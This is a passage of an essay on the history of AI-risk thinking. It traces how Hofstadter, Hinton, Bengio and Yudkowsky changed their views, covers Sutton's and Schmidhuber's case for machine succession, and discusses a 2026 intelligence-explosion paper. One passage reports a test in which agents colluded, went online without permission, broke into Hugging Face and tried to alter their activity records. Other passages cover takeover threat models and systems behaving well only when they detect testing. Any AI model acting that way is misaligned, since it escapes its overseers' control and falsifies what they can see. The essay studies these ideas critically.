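Douglas Hofstadter, who organised the Stanford symposium of 2000, has left the clearest record of a change of mind because interviewers kept asking him about it. In 2008 he said of the future Kurzweil predicted that "it certainly would spell the end of human life", according to Slashdot's *Douglas Hofstadter Looks At the Future*, but he thought it was too remote to alarm him. In an excerpt from the same interview in *Hofstadter on AI*, he was glad that AI still had "a very very long ways to go". He thought Kurzweil's optimism rested on a low opinion of the human mind.

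By June 2023 Hofstadter was terrified. He told Kim in *Doug Hofstadter*, an episode of her podcast, that he had once expected machines to take hundreds of years to get anywhere near a human mind, and even then to approach it without passing it. Now part of him thought it would take five years, part of him thought 20, and part of him had no idea.

Hofstadter changed his mind about when advanced AI would arrive and how capable it would become. He had always accepted that a machine could in principle rival a person, and in 2008 he already thought that a world of superhuman machines would be a disaster for people. *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI*, a LessWrong post about the podcast, says he had been voicing similar fears in private since at least 2014, before his public change of mind.

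He blamed a series of programs: Deep Blue, then the Go programs, then machine translation, and finally language models that could answer hard questions and write poetry. The language models also posed a problem for his theory of the mind. In his books he had explained the self as a "strange loop", a system that represents itself and reacts to what it represents. But signals pass through a language model's layers in one direction, and he had never expected deep thinking to come from such a network.

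Readers of the LessWrong post pointed out that language models do have a kind of loop. The model adds each fragment of text it produces to its input, then processes the whole input again to produce the next fragment. The readers disagreed about how much information this loop carries from one step to the next. If it carries a lot, language models may be less of a problem for Hofstadter's theory than he thought.

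Hofstadter still distrusted the machines. In a passage reprinted by The Decoder's *Douglas Hofstadter thinks GPT-4 may undermine the nature of truth* (2023), he called it "a deep mistake" to treat them as reliable authorities about the world. On the podcast, he described how ChatGPT had "proved" that every number of the form 3n + 1 is odd, which fails at n = 1. He feared where the systems were going and how quickly.

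In *Hofstadter on Strange Loops, Beauty, Free Will, AI, God, Utopia and Gaza*, an email interview with Horgan (2025), Hofstadter called a singularity "very possible" and said he was very frightened. He recalled an essay from about 1993, "Who will be we, in 2493?", on whether Moravec's mind children would count as "us". A few years later he changed the year to 2093, and by 2025 he was wondering about 2033.

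The essay is useful evidence about what caused Hofstadter's fear. He knew Moravec's idea by 1993 and heard Moravec and Kurzweil argue their case in person in 2000. The question had fascinated him for decades, but only working programs convinced him that it was urgent.

### Hinton on brains and copies

Geoffrey Hinton helped develop the methods that language models use, and he shared the 2018 Turing Award with Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun. He left Google in May 2023 so he could talk freely about the dangers of AI. He told the *New York Times* that he had thought machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer did. His new estimate was 5 to 20 years, though he didn't have much confidence in it.

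Hinton already had doubts about control in 2015, when he told the *New Yorker* that less intelligent things do not have a good record of controlling more intelligent ones. When Bostrom asked him why he continued the research, Hinton answered that the prospect of discovery was too sweet. He therefore knew the argument that AI was dangerous, and partly accepted it, when he still thought such machines were decades away.

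In 2023 he revised the date and also his opinion of how well machines learn compared with brains. Both learn by adjusting the strength of many connections. In a digital network each strength is a number, so thousands of computers can run exact copies of the network. Each copy can train on different material, compute how the connections should change, and send those changes to the others, so every copy learns from all the material.

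Brains can't do this, because each has different neurons and wiring, so one brain's connection strengths would be useless in another. A teacher has to put knowledge into sentences, and the pupil has to adjust their brain until they can produce similar answers. A sentence carries perhaps a hundred bits, while copies of a network with a trillion connections can exchange trillions of bits in one round.

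Hinton also pointed out that GPT-4 contained far more facts than any one person knows, even though a human brain has about 100 trillion connections and he estimated that the language models of 2023 had a trillion at most. He had long assumed that the brain had the better learning method, but he came to suspect that the usual way of training networks, which traces errors backwards through the connections to correct them, might be better.

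The argument about copying is strong, since companies do train networks this way. The argument about size is weaker, because GPT-4's greater knowledge came partly from training on more text than a person could read in thousands of lifetimes, and people learn many things from far fewer examples. Neither argument shows that the machines would be dangerous. For that, Hinton relied on the claim that gaining control would be useful to any system able to choose its own intermediate goals, whatever its final goal. Bostrom had made the same argument in *Superintelligence*.

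Kurzweil had made the point about copying by 2001. Hinton did not need to learn from Kurzweil that software can be copied, and he said he came to the point while trying to design low-power hardware that worked more like a brain.

### Bengio's change of mind

In March 2023 Bengio and other signatories of an open letter asked AI companies to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months. He told WNYC Studios that they had seen "the unexpected and rapid rise" of ChatGPT and then GPT-4. He thought there was a "non-negligible" risk that the technology would disrupt democracies in the short term, and that further advances could lead to loss of control.

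That July he told a US Senate subcommittee that he had previously expected human-level AI to take between a few decades and a century, but now thought it could come within two decades, or even a few years. He had worked towards intelligent machines for most of his career and already believed they were possible. The larger change was that he took the danger more seriously. He later said that he had come across the arguments before but had avoided thinking about them, partly because he wanted to feel good about his work.

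| | Expected date, before and after | Could machines surpass people? | Would they be dangerous? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hofstadter | Hundreds of years; then perhaps 5 to 20 | Had not imagined it; now expects it | Thought so by 2008 |
| Hinton | 30 to 50 years or more; then 5 to 20 | Thought so, but became much surer | Doubted human control by 2015 |
| Bengio | A few decades to a century; then within two decades | Thought so throughout | Paid little attention; now a main concern |

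All three men said that the behaviour of AI systems had changed their minds, and none of them gave Moravec, Kurzweil, Bostrom or Yudkowsky as the reason. Their own accounts are the only evidence of why they changed their minds, and people are not always good at explaining such changes. The timing is consistent with what they said, because all three spoke out within months of GPT-4's release. They may also have influenced one another. Hofstadter told Kim about an interview in which Hinton said that part of him regretted his life's work.

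But a chatbot that writes good poetry does not by itself suggest that machines might take over. That conclusion also requires a reason to think that a more capable system would escape control, and writers such as Wiener, Good, Bostrom and Yudkowsky had already given several. The new systems explain why the three men became worried in 2023, but much less about why they worried specifically about machines taking over. LeCun saw the same systems and did not become worried.

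### Why LeCun and Brooks were not persuaded

LeCun's main objection is that language models are the wrong kind of machine. One of his arguments is that their errors accumulate. If each fragment of text a model produces has a small chance, e, of introducing an error it cannot recover from, the chance that an answer of n fragments avoids such an error is (1 − e)^n. With an error rate of one in a thousand, an answer of 1,000 fragments avoids one 37 per cent of the time, and an answer of 10,000 fragments almost never does.

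This argument would be decisive if models could not correct their mistakes, but they often can. Chan and colleagues report that the best systems now complete research tasks that take human experts hours to days. The argument still explains why long tasks are hard, but it no longer seems to prove that they are impossible.

Another of LeCun's arguments is about data, and it has lasted better. By the age of four, a child has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the eyes send the brain about 2 million bytes a second, the child has taken in roughly 10^14 bytes, about as much as the text used to train a large language model. It would take a person hundreds of thousands of years to read that text. LeCun concludes that machines need to learn from the physical world, by predicting what will happen next and what their own actions would change. But much of what the eyes send is repetitive, and children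 who are born blind also grow up intelligent, so the number of bytes can't fully explain children's intelligence.

He expects human-level machines eventually, but not from language models, a position he still held in 2026. In late 2025 he announced that he was leaving Meta to start a company that would pursue a different approach. He also thinks such machines would be controllable. He argues that people want to dominate because evolution made them a social species, and that engineers need not build that desire into a machine.

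Yampolskiy lists this among the standard objections, as the view that drives for self-preservation and control have to be programmed in. Chan and colleagues describe the best recent evidence against it, which involves no desire to dominate. In a test, about 1,200 OpenAI agents were supposed to work on security problems separately. Instead, they coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission, broke into the AI company Hugging Face and tried to alter the records of what they had done. LeCun could fairly answer that these were badly designed systems of a kind he has always criticised, but they are the systems that companies are building.

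Rodney Brooks, who ran MIT's AI laboratory and co-founded the company that makes the Roomba vacuum, objects mainly to how people forecast AI's progress. He argues that they see a system perform one task well and assume it has the general competence of a person who could do the same, and that they underestimate how long it takes to make a new technology work reliably in ordinary places. On 1 January 2018 he published a list of dated predictions, which he has graded every year since. He did not expect a robot that seemed as intelligent and attentive as a dog before 2048, and he did not expect to live to see one that understood people as a six-year-old does.

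In September 2025 Brooks applied this to humanoid robots. Companies were trying to teach them to use their hands by showing them videos of people. Brooks pointed out that a human hand has about 17,000 touch sensors and that video records none of what they feel. Nobody has a large collection of touch data to train on, whereas companies building language models had text from the internet. This is Moravec's old observation that moving and handling things are harder for machines than chess. Brooks, who knew Moravec at Stanford, infers a much slower timetable from it.

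Brooks's objection is strong against forecasts of household robots but weaker against an intelligence explosion in software, where the machines would need to write code and run experiments on computers they already have.

### The paper of September 2026

The paper that Horvitz joined is about this kind of explosion. Its 22 authors include Hinton, Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. They define an intelligence explosion as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. They focus on software because a company can use an improved program to develop the next one almost immediately, while new chips and factories take years.

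They first estimate how many AI systems a company could run as researchers. OpenAI has enough computing power to produce about 10^13 tokens (fragments of text) a day. On a set of AI research tasks, models used about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. If a future system could do expert work with the same number of tokens, OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten. Many of them would presumably duplicate each other's work.

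Whether progress then speeds up depends on how quickly good ideas become harder to find. The authors let A stand for the quality of AI software. Once AI does all the research, their model is

dA/dt = c × A^(λ − β + 1)

Here c is a constant, λ measures how much extra researchers add, and β measures how much harder each improvement is than the last. Progress accelerates if λ is larger than β and slows down if it is smaller. Estimates from three areas of AI research average 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β. At those values, each doubling of software quality takes about 76 per cent as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes four and a half months, progress would be ten times as fast as today after about 17 months.

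This model clearly improves on the equations Moravec and Kurzweil wrote around 2000, which left out diminishing returns. But it shares a defect with Moravec's. By the same figures, the infinitely many remaining doublings would all fit into the next two months. The authors acknowledge that their model breaks down in this way and that physical limits would intervene, though they cannot say when.

The estimates are also shaky. For two of the three research areas, the range of plausible values includes some at which progress would slow down. The estimates come from years when computing power was also growing quickly, so some gains attributed to software may have come from hardware. The model leaves out shortages of computing power, and the authors say an explosion may be impossible if useful experiments have to grow in step with the largest training runs. They have no direct evidence on some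 other obstacles, such as training runs that last three months or more.

Tasks that are hard to automate are another obstacle. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes between making AI researchers cheaper to run and making them able to do more kinds of work. If they only become cheaper, the tasks they can't do eventually limit progress. If AI did 90 per cent of the work instantly and people did the rest at their usual speed, research would go at most ten times as fast.

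AI does not yet do all the research anywhere. Chan and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic, which was measuring its own product. By these figures, AI wrote over 80 per cent of the company's approved code by May 2026, and the share of research and development work it completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1 to 26 per cent between March and August. Chan and colleagues think productivity gains are still below the level needed for an explosion but are probably getting close, and they want companies to report standard figures to governments and outside auditors.

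Yampolskiy had argued that people who make their living from AI tend to play down its risks. Clark and Pachocki instead emphasized the risks and asked for closer scrutiny of their own employers. This was less of a sacrifice than it seems, because investors who hear that a product may soon transform the world also hear that it is powerful.

The paper credits computer scientists with the idea of machines that design better machines, and cites Good and Turing. It does not cite Vinge, Moravec, Kurzweil, Bostrom or Yudkowsky, but it does cite a book by Drexler for the hope that AI could hasten atom-by-atom manufacturing. Its references may not include everyone who influenced it.

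Besides Horvitz, Sheila McIlraith of the University of Toronto is another link to the 2009 panel. She was a member and is also an author of the new paper, though the interim report does not show what she personally believed at the time. Some of the panel had asked for a better definition of "intelligence explosion". According to a note at the end of the 2026 paper, defining an intelligence explosion precisely enough to measure it is still "an area for future work".

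## From welcoming machine successors to fearing them

Hinton and Bengio became alarmed in 2023 partly because they began to expect superhuman machines much sooner. An earlier date can't explain why Eliezer Yudkowsky came to fear such machines, because he already expected them and looked forward to them. At 17 he wanted them as soon as possible, and in 2025 he and Nate Soares published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

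The argument for welcoming machine successors, which Moravec had made in most detail, needs three premises:

1. Machines will surpass people in intelligence and take over from them.
2. The machines will inherit what people value, or find something better.
3. What matters is that value continues, not that the human species does.

If all three premises are true, the end of humanity is no worse than one generation giving way to the next. Someone who rejects the first expects no successors to welcome or fear. Someone who rejects the second expects the machines to take over and then do things that nobody has any reason to care about. Someone who rejects the third thinks it would be a terrible loss if people had to die to make room for even admirable successors.

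People have believed the second premise for two different reasons. Moravec thought machines would take on human values much as children do, because people would build and teach them, and because some machines would be former people. The young Yudkowsky thought a sufficiently intelligent machine would work out the right values for itself.

### The case for going faster

In November 1996 Yudkowsky announced his essay "Staring Into The Singularity" to the Extropians' mailing list. The announcement, *Sites* (Yudkowsky, 1996), says the essay includes an "Interim Meaning of Life": "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!" In a later message, *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, he traced his enthusiasm to the passage by Vinge in *True Names* and wrote that when he read it, he knew how he would spend the rest of his life.

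By 1997 Eliezer Yudkowsky had an argument for his ambition to build a superintelligence, which he reconstructed years later in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*. He did not know whether life had any meaning. If it had none, he reasoned, all outcomes were equally good, so that possibility gave him no reason to prefer one choice over another. If life did have a meaning, people had failed to agree on it and probably needed a superintelligence to find it.

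Suppose life has meaning with probability p, and that if it does, building a superintelligence is worth B and not building one is worth N. If meaningless outcomes are all worth zero, the expected values are pB and pN. The p cancels out, so building is the better choice whenever B is larger than N, however small p is. This does not show that B is larger than N. Yudkowsky assumed it was, because he expected that a machine that discovered the right thing to do would then do it.

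Yudkowsky also had an answer to the objection that a superintelligence might wipe out humanity. Either wiping out humanity was right, in which case nobody should object, or nothing was right or wrong, in which case building the machine couldn't be wrong either. He overlooked the possibility that wiping out humanity was wrong and the machine would do it anyway. He later traced the error to his idea of "should", which he had imagined as a force that would bind any mind able to derive it.

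### An institute to outrun nanotechnology

*The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 1999) proposed how to act on this argument. Yudkowsky thought nanotechnology was the technology most likely to exterminate humanity, and that the best protection was an AI powerful enough to prevent catastrophe. He therefore argued that programmers had to build a "seed AI" before anyone could fight a war with nanotechnology. This AI would improve itself "to the level where it can decide what to do next". His target date was 2010, preferably 2005.

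He wanted a non-profit institute, funded by rich supporters in Silicon Valley, to pay for the work. He also wrote that supporters should resist attempts to regulate AI and evade any regulations that passed. If laws became too inconvenient, he wrote, the project could move to Australia or, if necessary, China. He and others founded the Singularity Institute in July 2000 with start-up money from Brian Atkins.

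The document suggests that Yudkowsky cared about people. He wanted to share the singularity with as much of humanity as possible, and he counted a war that killed billions as at least a partial failure. He was in a hurry because he thought delay was deadly, and he saw no comparable danger in the AI itself. At this stage he relied heavily on the second premise and only lightly on the third.

His first doubt came that same year. In *That Tiny Note of Discord*, he recalls wondering whether some people would prefer an AI not to kill them even if life turned out to be meaningless. If he dismissed that preference on the grounds that nobody has to respect preferences in a meaningless world, the people who held it would have a reason to oppose his project and support a rival one. He could not bear the thought of a fight over the singularity. He also thought about Atkins, who was paying for the institute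 and presumably did not want to die.

This doubt was more about the third premise than the second, since it concerned what living people want for themselves. It seemed minor to him, and he tried to resolve it by designing a backup morality for the machine. That meant working out, for the first time, how anyone would put a morality into a computer. By his own account, this practical work changed his mind far more than the doubt that had prompted it.

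### Creating Friendly AI

The institute published the result, a near-book-length document titled *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, in June 2001. In it, Yudkowsky (2001) defined Friendly AI as the production of actions that benefit people and do not harm them, in systems advanced enough to make real-world plans. A solution could not depend on the machine having limited intelligence or false beliefs, because it would eventually outgrow both. He also thought it prudent to assume that nobody could restrain such a machine by force.

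He discussed a machine that, when asked to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical problem, converts the whole solar system into computers to do so, exterminating humanity in the process. He answered that everyone who hears the story recognises this as unfriendly. He wrote that if a machine fully understood the complicated judgements behind that reaction, there might be "no need for design compromises".

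However, a machine could understand that people would hate to lose the solar system and still prefer to have the proof. Much of the document is about designing goals, so Yudkowsky clearly no longer thought that intelligence would automatically lead to good behaviour. But he remained hopeful. He wanted a Friendly AI to correct its programmers' moral mistakes, and the table of contents has a minus sign beside both regulation and relinquishment, which Bill Joy had proposed as a remedy the year before.

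Other transhumanists liked the work. Drexler wrote that it had begun to fill one of the "greatest remaining blank spots" in the picture of humanity's future. Goertzel, who later rejected the institute's "Scary Idea", called it the most intelligent writing about AI he had read in many years.

Yudkowsky dates his full reversal to late 2002. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky (2008) writes that he looked back at his 1997 proposals and realised what they would have done if anyone had carried them out. Even after he took up Friendly AI, he had not really believed that the future could go wrong. He decided to stop trying to build a superintelligence until he knew how to make one safe, though he knew that saying so would lower his status among people who wanted to see code.

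Shane Legg was one of the readers who replied, two years before he co-founded DeepMind. He thought that making a powerful machine safe would take longer than building one, so anyone who insisted on solving safety first would probably not finish first. He also doubted that anyone could solve the problem without a concrete design to work on. Another reader answered that there was no point in reaching a bad outcome faster. Legg's prediction about who would finish first seems sound, but it gives everyone a reason to be afraid, because it implies that the first powerful machine will probably not be safe.

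These recollections come from posts that Yudkowsky wrote in 2008, when he was teaching readers how to reason and a story about his own mistakes was useful. But the documents of 1996, 1999 and 2001 support the outline of his account. The institute's purpose changed too. It had originally hoped to bring about an intelligence explosion, but *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, gives its aim as reducing the risk of a catastrophe from one.

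### Why intelligence does not guarantee good values

The orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom named in 2012, holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. Orthogonal lines are at right angles, so moving along one does not move you along the other.

A chess program, for example, looks ahead through the possible moves, scores the positions they lead to, and picks the move with the best score. If a programmer reverses the sign of every score, the program will look ahead just as well but pick moves that lead toward its own checkmate. Its ability to look ahead does not make winning a better goal than losing.

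The thesis contradicts the idea that a superintelligence would do the right thing because it was clever enough to work out what that was. In a debate on the economist Bryan Caplan's blog, Yudkowsky's version of the thesis included the claim that "moral internalism is false". Internalism is the view that anyone who truly recognises something as right is at least somewhat motivated to do it. Caplan (2016) found most of the statement too full of jargon to judge, but agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice".

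A philosopher who accepts internalism could reply that a machine without the motivation to do what is right has not recognised what is right, but only learned to predict what people call right. That may be the correct use of "recognise", but a machine that could predict moral judgements, physics and human behaviour without being motivated by any of them would be equally dangerous under either description.

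A mind also needs some starting point before it can improve its values, and someone has to supply it. In another post, *Could Anything Be Right?*, Yudkowsky asks what "should" could mean to someone who knows nothing about morality and has no idea how to find out.

The thesis includes the word "almost" partly because a very simple program cannot hold a very complicated goal. It is also only a claim that an intelligent machine with terrible goals is possible, and people might never build one. The argument that AI is dangerous therefore also needs instrumental convergence, the idea that control and resources help with almost any goal. Hinton used this idea too. Yudkowsky's standard example is a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips, which could use the atoms in people's bodies as material without hating anyone.

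### Whether people can pass their values on

Moravec's reason for trusting the machines is more compatible with the orthogonality thesis. An uploaded person would start with human values, and a machine that people had trained might acquire similar ones. The thesis implies that machines will not acquire such values automatically, so the question is how reliably people can instill them.

The AI researcher Bill Hibbard suggested training machines to value human happiness, which they would learn to recognise from signs such as facial expressions. Yudkowsky objected that such a machine might fill space with tiny molecular smiley faces. Hibbard answered that no superintelligence would be so easily fooled, and accused him of a "preference for drama over reason", a remark Yudkowsky quotes in *Magical Categories*.

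Hibbard was right that a superintelligence could tell a happy person from a picture of one, but the dispute is about which it would pursue. If every training example is a smiling person, "happy people" and "things shaped like smiles" both fit the examples perfectly, and the machine might pursue either. Trainers can add examples that separate the two, though only for mistakes they anticipate.

Yudkowsky and Soares make a more general form of this argument in their 2025 book. Companies train an AI system until it behaves as they want, rather than writing its goals into it line by line, and Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this can leave it with desires nobody intended. They compare this to evolution, which selected people for having descendants and produced a species that invented contraception. They conclude that nobody should build a superintelligence with present methods, and they want governments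 to agree to stop anyone from trying. In 1999 Yudkowsky had been ready to move to another country to escape governments that tried to stop such work.

The comparison with evolution is suggestive but incomplete. No one could inspect or correct motives as they evolved, while developers can test a system throughout its training and change what it learns. This is an advantage if the tests reveal the system's goals, but it helps much less if a capable system behaves well because it detects that it is being tested.

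Yudkowsky seems to have kept much of his earlier outlook. In *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* he wrote that his ultimate flaw was a lack of rigour, not his love of technology or of science fiction that celebrates the "siblinghood of sentience". He had dropped the second premise, and that account does not require him to value people only because they are human.

### Bostrom's change of emphasis

Nick Bostrom co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998. In an early essay, *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, he estimated the date much as Moravec had, from the brain's computing power and the growth in processor speed.

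Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) uses orthogonality and instrumental convergence to argue that the default outcome of an intelligence explosion could well be catastrophe. It also contains one of the best objections to trusting machine successors just because they are impressive. Bostrom imagines a civilisation with marvellous technology but no conscious beings to enjoy it, which he compares to a Disneyland without children. I. J. Good had judged in 1970 that a world of unconscious machines would be better than many human societies. On Bostrom's view, such a world would contain nothing of value, and people admiring its achievements from outside might not be able to tell.

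Unlike Yudkowsky, Bostrom did not reverse his views. He has always thought that the future might be wonderful or fatal, though he has written more about one or the other at different times. By 2002, while active in the transhumanist movement, he had listed a badly designed superintelligence among the ways humanity might end. He also kept his hopes after 2014. *Deep Utopia* (2024) is about what would give people's lives meaning if they had solved the problem of control and machines could do everything.

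### Sutton's case for succession

Richard Sutton of the University of Alberta is the most distinguished scientist who now argues for welcoming succession by machines. He won the 2024 Turing Award for helping to create reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns from the rewards its actions bring. He gave a 2023 talk called "AI Succession" and explained his reasoning most clearly in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel.

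In Patel's *Richard Sutton*, Sutton argues in four steps that succession is inevitable. First, no government or organisation represents humanity as a whole, and people do not agree on how to run the world. Second, researchers will eventually discover how intelligence works. Third, they will not stop at the human level. Fourth, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time. He allows that the successors might be augmented humans instead of pure machines, and that some outcomes would be worse than others.

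All four steps support the first premise. In 1997, Kevin Warwick also argued from the power that intelligence brings and reached much the same conclusion, but it frightened him. Sutton therefore needs separate reasons for hope, and he gives several.

One of Sutton's reasons for welcoming machine successors is pride. People have tried to understand their own minds for thousands of years, and building an intelligent machine would mean they had succeeded. Another reason comes from what he calls the point of view of the universe. He divides its history into four stages: dust gave rise to stars, stars to planets, planets to life, and life is now giving rise to designed beings. People already make intelligent beings by having children, but they can do so without knowing how intelligence works. Designers who did know could change it deliberately, and their machines could design further machines.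 In *The future of AI*, Sutton calls the move to designed beings the inevitable next big step in the universe's development, and asks people to meet it with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure".

Neither reason shows that the next stage would be good. A nuclear war would also be a major event in the planet's history. The order of the stages doesn't explain why designed beings are better than evolved ones, rather than just later and more powerful.

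Sutton's political argument is stronger. He asked Patel whether there are any values that everyone can accept, and Patel did not think so. If there are none, demanding that machines adopt "human values" means demanding that they adopt the values of whoever controls them. Sutton thinks it is aggressive to insist that the whole future develop as one group wants, and expects such demands to cause conflict. He also argues that most people have never had much say over nation states or nuclear weapons. He made a similar point to the interviewer Daniel Faggella, in an episode that Faggella subtitled "Humanity Never Had Control in the First Place".

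Sutton's alternative is what he calls decentralised cooperation. In his keynote at a 2025 conference in Edmonton, he recommended letting people and machines pursue different goals to their mutual benefit, according to BetaKit's *Richard Sutton warns against “centralized control” of AI regulation based on fear*. Markets work roughly like this, since a baker and a customer can trade without sharing the same goals.

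But the baker and the customer cooperate partly because neither can take what the other has. By Sutton's own fourth step, the machines would come to hold most of the resources and power, and might then have little reason to trade. Moravec had the same difficulty with his Exes. Sutton also told Patel that change should be voluntary, not imposed on people. That condition is humane, but it is hard to reconcile with his claim that succession is inevitable, since people who did not want it could not refuse.

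Sutton has been less persuasive about his opponents. He told a Shanghai audience in September 2025 that certain organisations and people who benefit from fear of AI had stoked it, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025). Some may well have, but AI researchers benefit from public calm, and neither motive affects whether the machines would be dangerous.

### Schmidhuber and the ants

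Jürgen Schmidhuber helped invent long short-term memory, a kind of neural network that many speech recognition and translation programs used before today's language models. He has long argued that humans are not the final stage in the universe's progress towards greater complexity. He expects intelligent machines to spread through the galaxy, because nearly all of its matter and energy lie beyond Earth.

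He reassures those left behind that superintelligent machines would mostly be interested in one another. They would soon lose interest in people, he argues, just as people pay little attention to ants. The comparison is less comforting than he intends, because people pour concrete over ants' nests when they want a road, even though they don't hate ants. Most machines might leave for distant resources, but a few that stayed could still use up the Earth.

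In Schmidhuber's version, unlike Moravec's, the machines need not love or remember their creators, but readers have to care about complexity itself to welcome such successors. Someone who cares instead about friendship, pleasure, or particular people has no reason to be pleased that the galaxy is becoming more complex.

### Whether the species matters

Sutton told Patel that it is "our choice" whether to see AIs as offspring and celebrate their achievements, or to be horrified by them. Patel replied that kinship offers little reassurance, since the Nazis were human too, and people who expected the next generation to be Nazis would be right to worry about handing over power. Sutton answered that he is open to change because he thinks the present state of the world is pretty bad. Patel pointed out that someone in tsarist Russia could want change and still have good reason to ask what kind before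 supporting the Bolsheviks. Sutton agreed that people should try to make the future good, but he warned them against feeling entitled to the future because they were here first. He thought they should work mainly towards their own local goals.

Patel suggested treating machines as sensible parents treat children. Such parents do not plan a child's career, but they try to teach honesty and a refusal to do harm, even though philosophers disagree about the foundations of morality. This is mostly an argument that the second premise needs to be secured. Sutton accepted some of this argument, and added that children will still develop values their parents find strange.

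The philosopher Bernard Williams attacked the third premise in his essay "The Human Prejudice", published in 2006, after his death. He imagined wise and fair-minded aliens who conclude that things would go better if they removed humanity. Anyone who judges only by total value, from no particular standpoint, might have to agree with them. Williams thought that people could reasonably refuse, and that the remaining question was which side they were on.

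Minsky called Horgan a racist for a milder objection and would presumably have said the same of Williams. The charge is fair against someone who thinks a conscious machine's suffering does not matter, but less so against someone who accepts that it matters and still does not want machines to replace people. Parents can likewise save their own child first without believing that other children are worth less.

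Defenders of succession have a good reply if the change is slow. Everyone alive today will die anyway, and people in the distant future might choose to become something else or to have machines for descendants. If they did, nobody would lose a life they wanted to keep. The objection is much stronger if the machines arrive within a few decades, as most people in this argument now expect, because the humans they replace would include people alive today, who were the subject of Yudkowsky's small doubt in 2000.

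### Who changed, and who did not

Hinton makes nearly the same forecast as Sutton but, unlike Sutton, does not welcome it. At a university event in Toronto, he guessed that machines would take over and that humanity was "just a passing stage" in the evolution of intelligence, then said he hoped he was wrong, according to the University of Toronto.

Yudkowsky is the only one of these figures who clearly went from welcoming machine successors to fearing them. He still forecast an intelligence explosion but reversed his opinion of what it would bring. Bostrom held both attitudes from early on. Hinton and Bengio mostly revised their timelines and their sense of urgency, and Joy was afraid as soon as he took the forecasts seriously. Sutton and Schmidhuber still welcome machine successors, as Yudkowsky did in 1996. Nobody seems to have surveyed how many AI researchers hold each view or used to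 hold another, so "from welcome to fear" is a poor description of the field as a whole.

Some writers still come to welcome machine successors. In an undated essay, *Arena Magazine* argues that a strange future has never stopped people from identifying with the next generation, and that the next generation may be made of silicon. In a recent review of *Mind Children*, the blogger Beren uses the phrase "good ending" for Moravec's future, in which uploaded humans gradually become indistinguishable from machines. He also notes that Moravec did not discuss how to give machines the right goals in the book, and did not seem to think it was a problem.

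## Whether the dual careers refute the two-lineage account

Recent histories of how AI risk thought began disagree about where Minsky, Moravec, Vinge and Kurzweil belong, and some omit one or more of them. Their dual careers make them hard to fit into an account that treats AI risk thought as either a branch of science or the product of a subculture.

### A history that begins with Turing

In their section on early ideas, Burden and colleagues describe Vinge as fearing the singularity and Kurzweil as optimistic about it. They don't name Minsky or Moravec there, although Minsky described machines with their own goals more directly in his 1984 epilogue than Good and Vinge did in the passages they quote.

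They mention that online communities formed in the 2000s, but their sections on Yudkowsky and Bostrom leave out the Extropians and the World Transhumanist Association. This omission makes it harder to date the Singularity Institute's shift from trying to hasten advanced AI to addressing its dangers, which they say is unclear. Yudkowsky's posts about his transhumanist youth at least narrow down the date by placing his own change of mind in late 2002.

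The omission is defensible in a chapter about how arguments developed, because a reader can follow the steps from Good to Bostrom without knowing which mailing lists Bostrom read. But it makes the history look more academic than it was.

### From eugenics to AGI

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who studies algorithmic bias, and Émile P. Torres, a philosopher and former longtermist, give a very different account in a 2024 paper. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from DAIR, the institute Gebru founded, introduces the paper with the questions of how AGI became a dominant goal in AI and why people want to build it.

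Gebru and Torres answer by grouping seven overlapping ideologies under the acronym TESCREAL: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Cosmism here means Goertzel's hope that intelligent beings will spread through space and re-engineer the universe. Rationalism refers to the community around Yudkowsky that tries to improve human reasoning. Effective altruists use evidence and calculation to do as much good as possible, and longtermists hold that effects on the far future are among the most important considerations in ethics.

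In a conversation printed as Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Torres called transhumanism the backbone of this bundle and traced it to eugenics. Early twentieth-century eugenicists wanted to improve humanity by controlling who had children, which would take many generations. Some also hoped for a species superior to humans. From the 1970s, genetic engineering offered the prospect of a faster method, as nanotechnology and AI did later, and modern transhumanists took up the eugenicists' aim with these technologies. Gebru identified Goertzel as the direct connection to AGI, which he wanted to build partly to create posthuman beings.

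Parts of this are easy to document. The biologist Julian Huxley popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957 and was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962, according to Globaïa's digest of the paper. Grba (2025), in *Insidious Imaginaries*, recounts that in 1996 Bostrom, then a postgraduate student, used a racial slur in an email to the Extropians' mailing list and argued that white people were more intelligent than black people. Bostrom apologised in 2023, but Grba complains that he did not withdraw the claim about intelligence.

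The step from transhumanism to AGI is weaker. Torres said that Goertzel named AGI in 2007, but others had used the term before him. The goal goes back to the Dartmouth proposal, which McCarthy wrote with Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon, as Bender (2026) notes in *Artificial Intelligence*. Transhumanists can therefore help explain why the goal revived around 2000, but not where it came from. Gebru said there had been "eugenicist undertones" in AI since McCarthy's time. That claim is much harder to check than Huxley's presidency, and she referred to other people's writing for the details.

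The thesis also fits some of the four pioneers better than others. Globaïa's digest of the paper lists Kurzweil under singularitarianism and does not mention the other three, though the paper itself may discuss them. Moravec wanted to leave biology behind, so he cared little about improving the human stock. Gebru and Torres could reply that he shared the deeper aim of replacing humanity with something superior. But if eugenics includes every wish for better successors, calling Moravec's view eugenic adds little to what he said himself.

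### Brennan's reply

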